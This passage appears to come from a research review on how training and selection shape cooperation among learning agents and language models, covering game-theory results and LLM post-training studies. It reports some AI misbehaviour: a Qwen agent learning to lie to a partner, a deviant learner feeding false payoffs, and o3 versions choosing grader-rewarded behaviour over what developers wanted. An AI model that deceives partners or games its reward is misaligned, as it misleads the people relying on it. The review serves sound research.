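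Value-learning agents can even leave ALLD without meeting any reciprocators. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved this for an agent playing a copy of itself that shares its table of value estimates, provided the starting estimates are optimistic within certain limits. Repeated mutual defection lowers the estimated value of defecting until it falls below that of cooperating, and both copies switch at once. At first they still defect after mutual cooperation, but the estimated value of doing so also falls, and they end up playing win-stay, lose-shift. Sharing a table makes this much easier because only random exploration can make one copy cooperate while the other defects.

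Even long-lasting cooperation between such learners may not be stable. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, simulated two agents that could not reciprocate because they had no memory of earlier moves. In one run the agents seemed to have settled on mutual cooperation, but it broke down after about two million steps, and they eventually fell into lasting oscillations. An agent that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so an error in its estimate of defection's value can persist for a very long time. Goll and colleagues found no such cooperative phase when all the estimates started high.

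### When one side learns and the other does not

In the models so far, every agent learns. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, compared learning by one side with learning by both, in a model where 448 cooperators and 192 defectors move around a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators give up some reward to produce a resource that everyone consumes, and crowding hurts all agents. Agents cannot change type and learn only where to move, each from its own reward, so the model is a test of whether a group keeps the benefits of cooperation when the cooperators cannot stop cooperating.

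The total payoff after 200 training episodes depended mainly on whether the cooperators learned.

| Who learns | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Nobody (random movement) | 2,199 |
| Defectors only | 2,205 |
| Cooperators only | 1,759 |
| Both, at equal rates | 1,977 |
| Both, cooperators four times as fast | 1,783 or 1,599, depending on the rates |

Cooperators learned to move towards richer patches and crowded together there. Production stayed the same, so the group gained little. When only cooperators learned, the total benefit from the resource rose by about 2% compared with random movement, while the loss from crowding more than doubled. Even the cooperators' average payoff fell, from 3.38 to 3.23. When both sides learned at equal rates, penalizing each agent during training for the crowding it imposed on others raised the total from 1,977 to 2,203.

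The effect of the defectors' learning depended on which cooperators they met. Zhang and Zhao took defectors trained alongside learning cooperators and placed them with cooperators that had trained among randomly moving defectors. The total payoff fell from 1,759 to 883. The same defectors had little effect on the payoff when placed with the cooperators they had trained alongside.

The ranking also changed with more training. After 200 episodes, the group did better when both sides learned than when only the cooperators did. Between episodes 1,400 and 1,600, it did worse when both sides learned, with an average total of 1,587 compared with 1,731 when only the cooperators did.

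## Selection on goals and learning rules

Self-interested gradient learners all pursue their own payoff, and only their strategies change. Training can also give an agent a different goal or learning rule that stays fixed while its strategy adapts. Selection may still remove such a disposition. An operator who keeps the highest-scoring agents selects on material payoffs, the rewards the game itself gives, regardless of the agents' goals. A goal that gives weight to other agents' payoffs then lasts only if agents with that goal score at least as high as agents without it.

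### A learning rule that combines fairness and efficiency

McAvoy and colleagues compared selfish learning with fairness-mediated team learning, the rule that aims for a higher combined payoff when the players' payoffs are close and a smaller gap when they are far apart. At each step, a learner considers changing one of its probabilities by up to 0.1. An agent with the fairness-mediated rule, or fair learner, works on the sum of the payoffs with probability

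ω = exp[−(π₁ − π₂)² / (2σ²)]

and on the gap otherwise, where π₁ and π₂ are the current payoffs and σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. With σ = 0.1, the learner always works on the sum when payoffs are equal. It does so 61% of the time when they differ by 0.1, and only 1% of the time when they differ by 0.3.

The pairs played a long repeated donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. They started from random strategies that respond to both players' last moves, and they stopped when neither had accepted a change for 10,000 steps. In 100,000 runs, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation about 6% of the time, and nearly all the others ended in mutual defection. When one was a fair learner, more than 99% of pairs ended up cooperating.

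Two selfish learners that start at ALLD (always defect) never leave it, but one fair learner is enough to bring about cooperation because it changes its partner's incentives. When a fair learner and a selfish one both start at ALLD, their payoffs are equal but low, so the fair learner tries to increase the sum and begins to cooperate occasionally. Its selfish partner benefits and keeps defecting, which opens a gap between their payoffs. The fair learner then accepts changes that narrow the gap, and these make its cooperation more conditional. Once it rewards cooperation strongly enough, the selfish partner gets a higher payoff by cooperating too.

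Neither objective works alone. A learner that optimizes only the sum tends to cooperate even while its selfish partner defects, as the summed-reward agents in Trust-and-Split did. If it optimizes only the gap, mutual defection already scores perfectly because the gap is zero, and runs often ended with equal but low payoffs. Keeping the gap but replacing the sum with the learner's own payoff gave results much like those of two selfish learners.

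A learner's concern for fairness also affects how it responds to extortion. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing it was one. Against both a strongly extortionate program and a strongly generous one, people earned most by always cooperating, and a given increase in cooperation raised their earnings by the same amount. They initially cooperated 31% of the time with both programs, but by the end they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous one and 33% with the extortionate one. In simulations, fair learners also failed to cooperate fully with the extortioner, while selfish learners gave in to it.

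### How long learners have before selection

To study selection, McAvoy and colleagues let pairs learn for a fixed number of steps, recorded each learning rule's average payoff, and put these payoffs into the replicator equation. The fair rule is sure to take over only if it can invade a population of selfish learners and keep selfish learners out once it is common.

In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, neither condition holds when selection takes place after fewer than about 20 learning steps. By then the fair learner has lost payoff by cooperating, but its partner has not yet learned to cooperate in return, so selfish learning takes over. With somewhat more steps, whichever rule is common enough at the start takes over. Beyond about 60 steps, both conditions hold, and the fair rule takes over from any starting share.

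It does so even though a selfish learner never earns less than its fair partner in any of the games studied. The generous strategies that resist extortion also lose or draw every match, but selfish learners do badly against one another. An operator who compared the two agents in a single match, or ended the trial too early, would therefore keep the wrong one.

The fair rule's advantage depends on the game. In a stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other's move. In a snowdrift game, cooperating is the best reply to a defector. In a hero game, both players earn more when their moves differ, but they disagree about who should make which move. The table gives the share of pairs that reached an approximately efficient outcome and the result of selection when learners have a long time to adapt.

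| Game | Two selfish learners | One fair, one selfish | Result of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 6% | over 99% | fair rule takes over |
| Prisoner's dilemma where taking turns is best | 5% | over 99% | fair rule takes over |
| Prisoner's dilemma where taking turns is worst | 3% | 20% | fair rule takes over |
| Stag hunt, taking turns better than mutual defection | 63% | 90% | fair rule takes over |
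| Stag hunt, taking turns worst | 38% | 60% | fair rule takes over |
| Snowdrift where mutual cooperation is best | 25% | 98% | fair rule takes over |
| Snowdrift where taking turns is best | over 99% | over 99% | nearly neutral |
| Hero game | over 99% | over 99% | nearly neutral |

When taking turns cooperating is worse than mutual defection, a single cooperator lowers the pair's total payoff, so a fair learner can make the pair less likely to end up in mutual defection but cannot lead its partner out of it.

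Selfish learning can persist in the last two games because selfish learners already earn the highest possible average payoff. They share it fairly in only 22% of snowdrift runs and 32% of hero runs, but the replicator equation does not include inequality, so selection does not favour fairness where selfish agents are already efficient. The fair rule also takes longer to settle in these games, which gives selfish learning a clear advantage when the learning period is short.

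These results cover only two learning rules, so they do not show that the fair rule would resist all others. McAvoy and colleagues also adjusted σ for each game, usually to the value that earned the fair learner the most against a selfish partner, although using 0.25 for every game gave similar results.

### What a learner knows about its partner's payoffs

The fair learner needs some information about its partner's payoff to tell whether a change would raise the total payoff or narrow the gap. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, examined rules that use only a player's own past moves and payoffs. Some of these rules lead a group to the highest total payoff if everyone follows them, but Shah and Marden proved that for every such rule there is a game in which one player gains by switching to a different rule.

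Their proof uses a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 0.5 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0.8 and the cooperator gets 0. The deviant follows the common rule but gives it false payoffs, reporting 0.8 as 0.9, 0.5 as 0.02 and 0.2 as 0.01. The rule then leads the pair to maximize the sum of the partner's payoff and the deviant's false one. This sum is 0.52 for mutual cooperation but 0.9 when only the deviant defects. The pair therefore settles on that outcome, and the deviant gets 0.8 instead of 0.5.

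The partner cannot detect the deviation, because everything it observes is consistent with an honest player in a different game. In a population that followed the common rule, such a deviant would spread while rare. The theorem doesn't cover the fair rule, which also uses the partner's payoff, but a fair learner that relied on its partner to report that payoff could be deceived in the same way.

An agent can also protect itself by learning a strategy that keeps payoffs equal whatever its partner does. In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent against a succession of 100 random partners that did not learn. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. A selfish partner could raise its own payoff only by raising the agent's by about the same amount, so mutual cooperation was the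 partner's best outcome.

The learner trained only for fairness did poorly because it met its goal once payoffs were equal with its current partner, even if both were defecting. The 2025 agent instead learned to keep payoffs equal against any partner, which gave its selfish partner an incentive to find the efficient outcome for both of them. The method also raised average payoffs in a game with infrequent rewards, although the selfish learner sometimes failed to find the better outcome.

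### Visible and hidden goals

Economists have a simpler model of selection on goals, called the indirect evolutionary approach. Agents choose whatever best serves their own goals, usually by playing an equilibrium, and the resulting material payoffs determine which goals spread. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) credits Güth and Yaari (1992) with pioneering it. The approach leaves out the learning process, which matters when a game has several equilibria, but it isolates the effect of seeing a partner's goal.

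Suppose two agents each decide once whether to contribute to a project. If both contribute, each earns 5, and if neither does, each earns 2. If only one contributes, it earns 1 and the other earns 4. A selfish agent contributes only if it expects its partner to contribute. An agent that maximizes the sum of both payoffs always contributes, because the first contribution raises the total from 4 to 5 and the second raises it to 10.

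Now put one such agent in a population of selfish agents that do not contribute.

- **If its goal is visible,** its partner sees that it will contribute and contributes too. Both earn 5. The selfish agents mostly meet one another and earn 2, so concern for others spreads.
- **If its goal is hidden,** its partner expects an ordinary selfish agent and does not contribute. The concerned agent earns 1, less than the selfish agents' 2, so concern for others dies out.

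A hidden concern does better if it is already common. Once more than half the agents always contribute, even selfish agents earn more by contributing, and everyone earns 5. Selection then neither favors nor disfavors the concern, so the share of agents with it can drift, and cooperation may continue even after the concern that produced it is gone.

Making an agent's goal visible helps the agent only if it changes what the partner does. In a single round of the running prisoner's dilemma example, a selfish partner that knows it faces a cooperator still earns more by defecting, so the summed-reward agent gets 0 whether or not its goal is visible. To do well in this game, an agent needs a goal that lets it cooperate with some partners and defect against others.

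*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) varies the probability that agents can see a partner's goal, from never to always. If goals are always visible, a stable outcome must be efficient. If they are never visible, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, which in a prisoner's dilemma played once means mutual defection.

The first result rests on an argument known as the secret handshake. Suppose a population of defectors contains a few mutants that defect against the residents but cooperate with partners they recognise as fellow mutants. Mutants and residents both earn 1 against residents. If each mutant independently recognises another with probability p, two mutants in the running example earn an average of 1 + 3p − p = 1 + 2p from each other. This is more than 1 for any positive p, so even a 1% chance of recognition gives the mutants a small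 advantage.

Mutual defection can therefore become unstable even when agents very rarely see each other's goals. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, give a prisoner's dilemma between separate populations in which this happens for any positive probability of observing a partner's goal. The observations must be reliable, however. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that if each observation reveals almost nothing, every strict Nash equilibrium remains stable no matter how often agents observe each other. Occasional clear evidence about a partner's goals is therefore better for spreading a cooperative goal this way than constant vague evidence.

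### Deception

When agents can see each other's goals, mimics can exploit this by appearing cooperative and then defecting. Most models of the indirect approach fix how well agents can see goals, but selection could also act on the ability to hide or fake them. In Heller and Mohlin's model, each agent has a goal and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. An agent may deceive a less sophisticated partner, with a probability that depends on both their levels. The deceiver sees its partner's goal and chooses what the partner believes the deceiver will do. Without deception, the agents see each other's goals.

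Heller and Mohlin found that in almost all games only efficient outcomes can be stable, even when the cost of deception is low. In games where players can punish one another, such as the prisoner's dilemma, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. The effective cost is the lowest value, across all higher cognitive levels, of a level's cost divided by its chance of deceiving an agent at the lowest level.

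In one round of the running example, defecting against a cooperator gains 1. Suppose deception costs 0.2 per match. If it succeeds 10% of the time, its effective cost is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, and a deceiver among cooperators earns 3 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 2.9. Cooperators earn 3 from one another, so cooperation is stable. If deception succeeds half the time, its effective cost is 0.4 and the deceiver earns 3.3, so cooperation is not stable. Mutual defection is not stable either, because it is inefficient, so the population has no stable state.

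The results on learning and on visible goals both support the idea that a cooperative goal can last among agents that meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma if partners can reliably detect the goal, or can learn to respond to the behaviour it produces, and if selection is slow enough for that response to bring a benefit. The fair learner needs only a partner that can learn to respond to its behaviour, since a selfish learner can adapt to conditional cooperation without knowing the goal behind it.

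### When agents with the same goal meet

Hidden goals can also survive if agents with the same goal meet more often than chance would have it. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, studied agents that give weight 1 − κ to their own payoff and weight κ to the payoff they would get if their partner did the same as they do. If x is the agent's strategy and y its partner's, such an agent maximizes

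(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, and one with κ = 1 acts as it would want everyone to act, which is a version of Kant's principle. Alger and Weibull found that the stable value of κ equals the index of assortativity, which is the chance that a rare mutant meets another mutant of its own type. The index is zero under random matching, so selfishness is stable.

Let the index be s, and suppose a rare mutant plays x among residents that play y. The mutant meets residents with probability 1 − s and its own kind with probability s, so its average payoff is (1 − s)π(x, y) + sπ(x, x). Residents with κ = s maximize this same expression, so they already play the strategy that would be best for a mutant. As Alger and Weibull explain, a mutant can therefore at best equal their payoff.

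In one round of the running example, cooperating changes the agent's own payoff by −1 and the payoff from both doing the same by +2. The agent therefore cooperates when −(1 − κ) + 2κ > 0, or when κ exceeds one third, which is again the cost-to-benefit ratio. An agent with κ = 1/2, which gives the two concerns equal weight as the moral version of GPT-4o was trained to do, would always cooperate. A rare defector among such agents earns 4 − 3s, compared with their 3, so it can invade whenever the index is below one third. (In repeated games, assortment also affects how easily reciprocity spreads.)

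### Evolving goals in reinforcement learning

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested selection on goals in reinforcement learning agents. Groups of five, drawn from a population of 50, played two apple-collecting games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the field to clean a polluted water source, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, so players can destroy the supply by picking apples too quickly.

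Each agent learned from the game's reward plus an internal reward. A small neural network calculated the internal reward from all five players' recent earnings, and selection acted on this network while the agent continued to learn how to behave. Without an internal reward, groups earned about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, where 400 is what a group earns by collecting as fast as possible.

Giving each agent its own reward network did not help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest when selection favoured individual earnings and groups formed at random. Groups did very well when Wang and colleagues instead matched agents by how cooperatively they had recently behaved, for example by ranking them on time spent cleaning in Cleanup. This matching did not help agents without reward networks, so success required both an internal reward that responded to others' earnings and cooperative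 partners.

Such matching requires a reliable measure of cooperation, which many settings lack. Wang and colleagues therefore tried another design, which kept random matching but gave all five players in a match the same reward network. They judged the network by the group's total earnings and each player's learned behaviour by that player's own earnings. Groups of players did as well as they did under cooperative matching.

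The group score may matter less than it appears to, because when all five players share a network, their average individual earnings are always one fifth of the total, so either score would rank the networks in the same order. The cooperative goal is protected because it never competes with a selfish one in the same match. In Alger and Weibull's terms, the index of assortativity for goals is 1, even though the agents' learned behaviour is mixed at random. An operator could arrange this by giving every agent in a group the same goal and comparing whole groups, but the result would not apply once agents with other goals joined.

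The evolved networks also differed between the games. In Cleanup, an agent only needed to find other players' earnings rewarding. Harvest needed a more complex network, perhaps because agents also had to discourage others from taking too many apples. A goal that selection favours in one environment may therefore work poorly in another. The agents saw one another's earnings exactly, and Wang and colleagues left noisy or deceptive signals for later work.

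## How further training changes cooperation in language models

Most of the learners described so far start from random strategies. A language model has already learned from human writing and its developer's earlier training, and it often cooperates before anyone rewards it for playing a game. Developers then keep training it, sometimes on games with other agents but far more often on tasks without them. Either kind of training can change how readily it cooperates.

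### Training on an agent's own score

Piche and colleagues trained language models from three families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, on three games, rewarding each model for its own score. Both players in a match were copies of the model in training. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), plays several games from the same random starting conditions and makes the moves from a game more likely if its score was above the average of the others. A move's score includes points from later rounds, so a model could in principle learn that cooperating now brings cooperation later.

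The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Trust-and-Split, and Split No-Comm, a bargaining game in which two players divide hats, books and balls without communicating. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players know all the values. They submit their claims at the same time. If together they claim more items than there are, each gets a share in proportion to its claim.

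Suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 each to Alice and 1 each to Bob. If both claim all ten, they get five each, so Alice earns 50 and Bob earns 5. If Bob claims none, Alice gets all ten and earns 100, so Bob gives up 5 and Alice gains 50. Ten coins in Trust-and-Split produce the same payoffs. Both games therefore resemble a donation game with a cost-to-benefit ratio of one tenth, so in a long game even weak reciprocity from a partner should make cooperation worthwhile.

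Average rewards nevertheless ended up at the level of mutual greed in every game and for every model family. In Split No-Comm, that level is 82.5 per player per round, compared with a maximum of about 128. The games' fixed length, which can make defection attractive near the end, does not seem to explain the result, since Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained on games of random length.

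The models became greedy in different ways. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above the greedy payoff and gradually fell to it. In the two bargaining games, the Qwen models briefly scored higher than greedy players before their scores collapsed, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and moved directly to greedy play. The evidence that training removes existing cooperation therefore comes from the prisoner's dilemma and the Qwen bargaining runs. The Llama and Gemma models seem to have become greedy as they learned to play the bargaining games.

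In Split No-Comm, the trained agents made the highest possible claim for every item, including items worth more to their partner. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other truthfully which hand they held, and then each claimed all the coins. Honesty may have survived because each partner claimed everything regardless of what it was told, so lying earned no more than telling the truth. The Qwen agent trained against the frozen GPT-OSS-120B, which acted on the messages it received, did learn to lie.

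Piche and colleagues also tried mixing in matches against earlier versions of the agent. All three runs in each game still ended in greed. (Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping, prevented this in most Qwen runs.)

These results fit the theory of self-interested gradient learning, in which identical agents that learn at the same rate keep cooperating only if they start with enough reciprocity. But average rewards cannot show how strongly each model punished greed before training. The models may have started with almost no reciprocity in the bargaining games, or they may have had some and lost it during noisy training. The difference matters to developers because only the first explanation suggests that more reciprocal models would have kept cooperating.

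### When the reward covers only one round

Self-interested training can remove cooperation even when the partner reciprocates perfectly. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model, against a tit-for-tat (TFT) partner, using the payoffs from the running example. The model saw only the previous round's moves and answered with one of two arbitrary labels. When its reward was its own payoff, it learned to defect.

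In a long game this is a poor reply to TFT. It probably arose because each move was rewarded only with that round's payoff, which defecting always raised by 1. The training gave a cooperative move no credit for the cooperation it would bring back, which amounts to setting δ to zero. Piche and colleagues' method did count later rounds, and a learner they trained against a fixed reciprocating agent learned to cooperate.

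Tennant and colleagues compared this reward with three moral ones. The deontological reward, based on following a rule, subtracted 3 whenever the model defected against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The third reward combined the model's own payoff with the deontological penalty. The table shows how much the model's reward for a round changes if it defects instead of cooperating.

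| Reward | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | Strategy this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | +1 | +1 | ALLD |
| Deontological | −3 | 0 | any that returns cooperation |
| Utilitarian | −2 | −2 | ALLC |
| Own payoff and deontological | −2 | +1 | TFT |

The trained models' behavior largely matched these numbers. With the utilitarian reward, the model learned mutual cooperation with TFT. In later tests against a partner that moved at random, it cooperated almost every time, whatever the partner had just done, so it would be easy to exploit, like the summed-reward agents in Trust-and-Split. The combined reward is the only one of the four that directly teaches a model to return both cooperation and defection. The model trained on it cooperated and defected about equally often but avoided defecting against a partner that had just cooperated.

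The deontological reward only discouraged betraying cooperators. It favoured neither cooperation nor defection in response to a defector, and the model's behaviour in that case was less consistent. During training, the model came to prefer cooperation in general, but in later tests with new labels for the moves, it mostly defected after a defection. A developer who wanted the model to keep retaliating would therefore have to reward retaliation.

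It also matters whether a model has learned a goal or only a strategy that served the goal during training. Tennant and colleagues tested their models on four other games, including one in which players sometimes have to defect to maximize the total payoff. The utilitarian model kept cooperating in that game, so it seems to have learned to cooperate rather than to maximize the total. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two training labels, the models' behaviour changed, which suggests they had partly learned a preference for a particular label.

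More varied training material may produce traits that generalize better. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model on realistic conversations about health, law, engineering and other subjects, rewarding traits such as honesty, universal fairness and concern for human welfare. It found evidence that such training can make a model behave better in other situations too. But those traits are closer to general goodwill than to reciprocity, and an agent with plenty of goodwill can still be easy to exploit.

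### Selfish training before and after moral training

In some runs, Tennant and colleagues also trained the model on its own payoff for 500 episodes and then on the deontological or utilitarian reward for another 500. Cooperation recovered, though not to the level that models reached when they trained on a moral reward for all 1,000 episodes. In the later tests, the models with mixed training played much like those trained on moral rewards alone. The effects of 500 episodes of selfish training were therefore easy to reverse in this small model.

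Tennant and colleagues did not test whether cooperation survives later selfish training, because none of their six training conditions has cooperative training followed by selfish training. The self-interested runs of Piche and colleagues come close, because those models started with some cooperative habits and then trained on their own scores. But the habits were by-products of general training, so they may have been weaker than a disposition produced by deliberately training the models to cooperate. Piche and colleagues did train cooperators on the summed reward, but used them as test partners for other agents.

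A direct test could take models trained on the utilitarian reward and on the combined reward, then retrain both to maximize their own payoff, with each playing copies of itself. If the reward covered only one round, theory predicts that both would eventually defect. If it counted later rounds, the utilitarian models should still stop cooperating, because their partners would keep cooperating after a defection. The models trained on the combined reward would be more likely to keep cooperating, because their partners would retaliate.

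Such a test would also have to run long enough, because policy gradient methods are slow to change a choice the model almost always makes. A model that cooperates 99% of the time could keep cooperating through a short trial even if defection earned more reward. Experimenters could check for this by forcing occasional defections and measuring whether the model's reward went up.

### Training that involves no other agents

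Most further training is unrelated to games. Developers usually start with a base model, which predicts text, and train it to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then optimize it for answers that people prefer or that earn a reward, such as correct solutions to math problems. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the released versions of seven open models at these three stages.

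Copies of each version played one another in groups for 200 rounds, and were told that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. Before every move, the players saw a record of either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. The main results are averages over six games in which each player chooses between a cooperative and an uncooperative action.

| Stage | Average change in cooperation from 2 to 40 visible rounds | Models in which cooperation fell |
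|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.2 points | 2 of 7 |
| After SFT | −8.1 points | 7 of 7 |
| After preference or reward training | −10.9 points | 7 of 7 |

Researchers call this decline the memory curse. Most of the increase in the curse appears during SFT, before any optimization for rewards. The decline is 6.9 points larger after SFT than in the base models, but the seven models differed a lot, and the spread of results implies a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 13.7 points, which only just excludes zero. The further 2.8-point increase after preference or reward training could easily be due to chance.

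The later versions also cooperated less overall. In one game, a three-player donation game, each donation gave the other two players a combined benefit of 1.1 to 2.4 times the donor's cost. With 40 visible rounds, the base models donated about 54% of the time, the SFT versions about 14% and the final versions about 10%. Retaliation could have sustained cooperation even at the lowest benefit, because the cost-to-benefit ratio was 91%, below the 99% chance of another round.

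It is less clear that the base models were disposed to cooperate in the first place. They donated 53% to 54% of the time at every benefit-to-cost ratio, close to the 50% expected from random choice, even though full cooperation earns each player 14 times as much at a ratio of 2.4 as at 1.1. Post-training may therefore have taught the models to pay attention to payoffs and to one another, and some of the "cooperation" they lost may have been close to random.

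This cannot be the whole explanation, because some base models responded to the situation. In a game where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, the base models' average volunteering rate fell from 81% to 70% as the cost of volunteering rose. Two of the seven base models also cooperated 6 to 8 points less when they saw the longer record. The later versions may both understand the incentives better and be less willing to cooperate, and the averages do not separate the two.

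### How a longer record reduces cooperation

Liu and colleagues suggest that the decline reinforces itself. If a model cooperates less after seeing a defection, its partners see more defection and may cooperate less too. Models choose their moves partly at random, so occasional defections are likely even in a cooperative group. With 40 visible rounds, an early defection stays in view for much longer. If the players are quick to stop cooperating and slow to resume, cooperation can decline much as it does between two TFT players after a mistake.

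In self-play, however, changing the model changes both the player and its partners. Liu and colleagues therefore also gave different versions the same records from earlier games and asked each for a single decision in a public goods game, in which players can contribute to a pool that is multiplied and shared equally. When the instructions gave a 99% chance of another round, seeing the records lowered contributions by 16 points in the SFT versions and 22 points in the final versions. Part of the memory curse therefore comes from how the models respond to a given history, not only from the histories they create together.

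When the models reduced their contributions, they seemed to be reacting to past behaviour out of habit more than planning to influence later rounds. In another condition, the instructions told them that this was the last round, when contributing always lowers a player's own payoff and nobody can respond. The records still lowered contributions by 16 points in the SFT versions and 12 in the final ones. This habit of reacting could help deter defectors, but without enough forgiveness it also damages cooperation among copies of the same model.

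Tests of single decisions can miss this problem. In a public goods game, the final versions' contribution rate was 8.6 points higher than the SFT versions' in one-shot play, but 0.8 points lower in repeated play with 40 visible rounds. The shift was most consistent in the volunteering game, where the final versions went from 2.7 points ahead in single decisions to 7.3 points behind in repeated play, and the gap moved in that direction in all seven models.

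Later training can also bring some cooperation back. Liu and colleagues followed one model, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages, starting with the base model. After training on human preferences, reinforcement learning on instruction following raised the model's average cooperation in both single decisions and repeated play. But at all six later stages, the model still had a larger memory curse than it did at the base stage. A model's average rate of cooperation can therefore change separately from its sensitivity to a long record.

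These results do not isolate the effect of learning alongside other agents. The comparison covers only versions that developers released, and each training stage changed the data, the objective and the amount of training at once. The developers also did not train these models to beat other learners in the games. The results therefore show how general post-training can change cooperation as a side effect, while in Piche and colleagues' runs, rewards from a game changed the model directly.

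### Replacing one release with the next

Cooperation can change even more when operators upgrade to a newer release. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation fell across successive OpenAI models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose across Google's, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

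The OpenAI comparison exaggerates the change over time because it ends with a smaller class of model than it began with. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation still fell sharply, from 50.3% to 38.5% and then 6.3%. But the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline did not extend to every newer model. An operator that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would have lost most of the cooperation, whatever the cause.

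Similar rates of cooperation can also come from different strategies. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer respond. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that the Claude model may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that the model may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game. In further training, a model that cooperates only to influence its partner should stop when its partner stops responding, while a model that values cooperation may continue and be exploited.

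### Why traits spread that nobody rewards

It may seem odd that training on mathematics or helpful answers should affect how a model plays a donation game. One possible explanation is that training strengthens whatever tends to accompany rewarded answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes under selection. Let s be the score of an answer for some trait, w the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability, and Δs any change in the score of the answer itself. The average score then changes by

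Cov(w, s) + E(w Δs).

The first term is the covariance between w and s. It is positive when the step favours answers that have more of the trait. The second term accounts for any change in the same answer's score after the step, for instance because the internal activity behind it has changed.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers have some trait, and those answers earn an average reward of 0.7 while the others average 0.6. If a training step multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to its reward, the share with the trait rises to 0.21/0.63, or 33.3%. The trait spreads even if it contributes nothing to the reward, because it happens to occur in answers that earn more.

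Cooperation can be such a trait. If a model cooperates with probability p and the score is 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, the covariance between score and payoff is p(1 − p) times the payoff for cooperating minus the payoff for defecting. This is the replicator equation for two strategies. In a prisoner's dilemma that rewards each round separately, the payoff difference is negative, so cooperation falls. In training on other tasks, no payoff matrix determines the sign, so cooperation could rise or fall depending on the qualities that accompany it in the model's answers. That would be consistent with the opposite trends Affonso found at OpenAI and Google, though it is not evidence that hitchhiking caused them.

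The researchers tested the equation by training a model for 20 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. The traits were patterns of activity in the model's twelfth layer. Training changed only later layers, so the same answer always produced the same activity in the twelfth layer, and the equation's second term was zero. The predicted changes closely matched the measured ones, both for patterns initially correlated with reward and for neutral ones. The patterns levelled off early, while the share of correct answers kept rising.

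The experiment is good evidence about how to track a trait, but weaker evidence about what causes it to spread. The Price equation is true by definition if its terms are measured exactly, so the experiment mainly tests whether researchers can estimate those terms well enough. Applying the same method to cooperation would mean scoring a model's behaviour in games at many points during ordinary post-training. The equation doesn't require an explicit reward, so researchers could also use it to study supervised fine-tuning, where most of the memory curse appeared.

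Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) addresses the same problem with Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Its co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to study one such trait, reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward. The post hypothesizes that more varied training makes this trait more likely to emerge. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed, and a log-log plot of the variety needed against the starting frequency is close to a straight line.

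If this is right, varied training could make cooperation more dependent on incentives. A model that had learned to seek reward would cooperate in games where cooperation increased its reward and defect where it did not, even if its average rate of cooperation stayed the same. A habit of cooperating in every game would spread only if it brought enough reward on average across the environments.

The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught them that their grader would reward one behavior while their users or developers wanted another. The later versions chose the rewarded behavior more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement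 learning, and did not find the effect. This failed replication does not refute the original finding, because the two models differ in too many ways, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect.

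## Training agents to cooperate with partners that learn

A self-interested learner, also called a naive learner, ignores how its behaviour changes what its partner learns. Opponent shaping adds this effect to the training signal, in the hope that agents will then find it worthwhile to teach their partners to cooperate.

### Looking one step ahead

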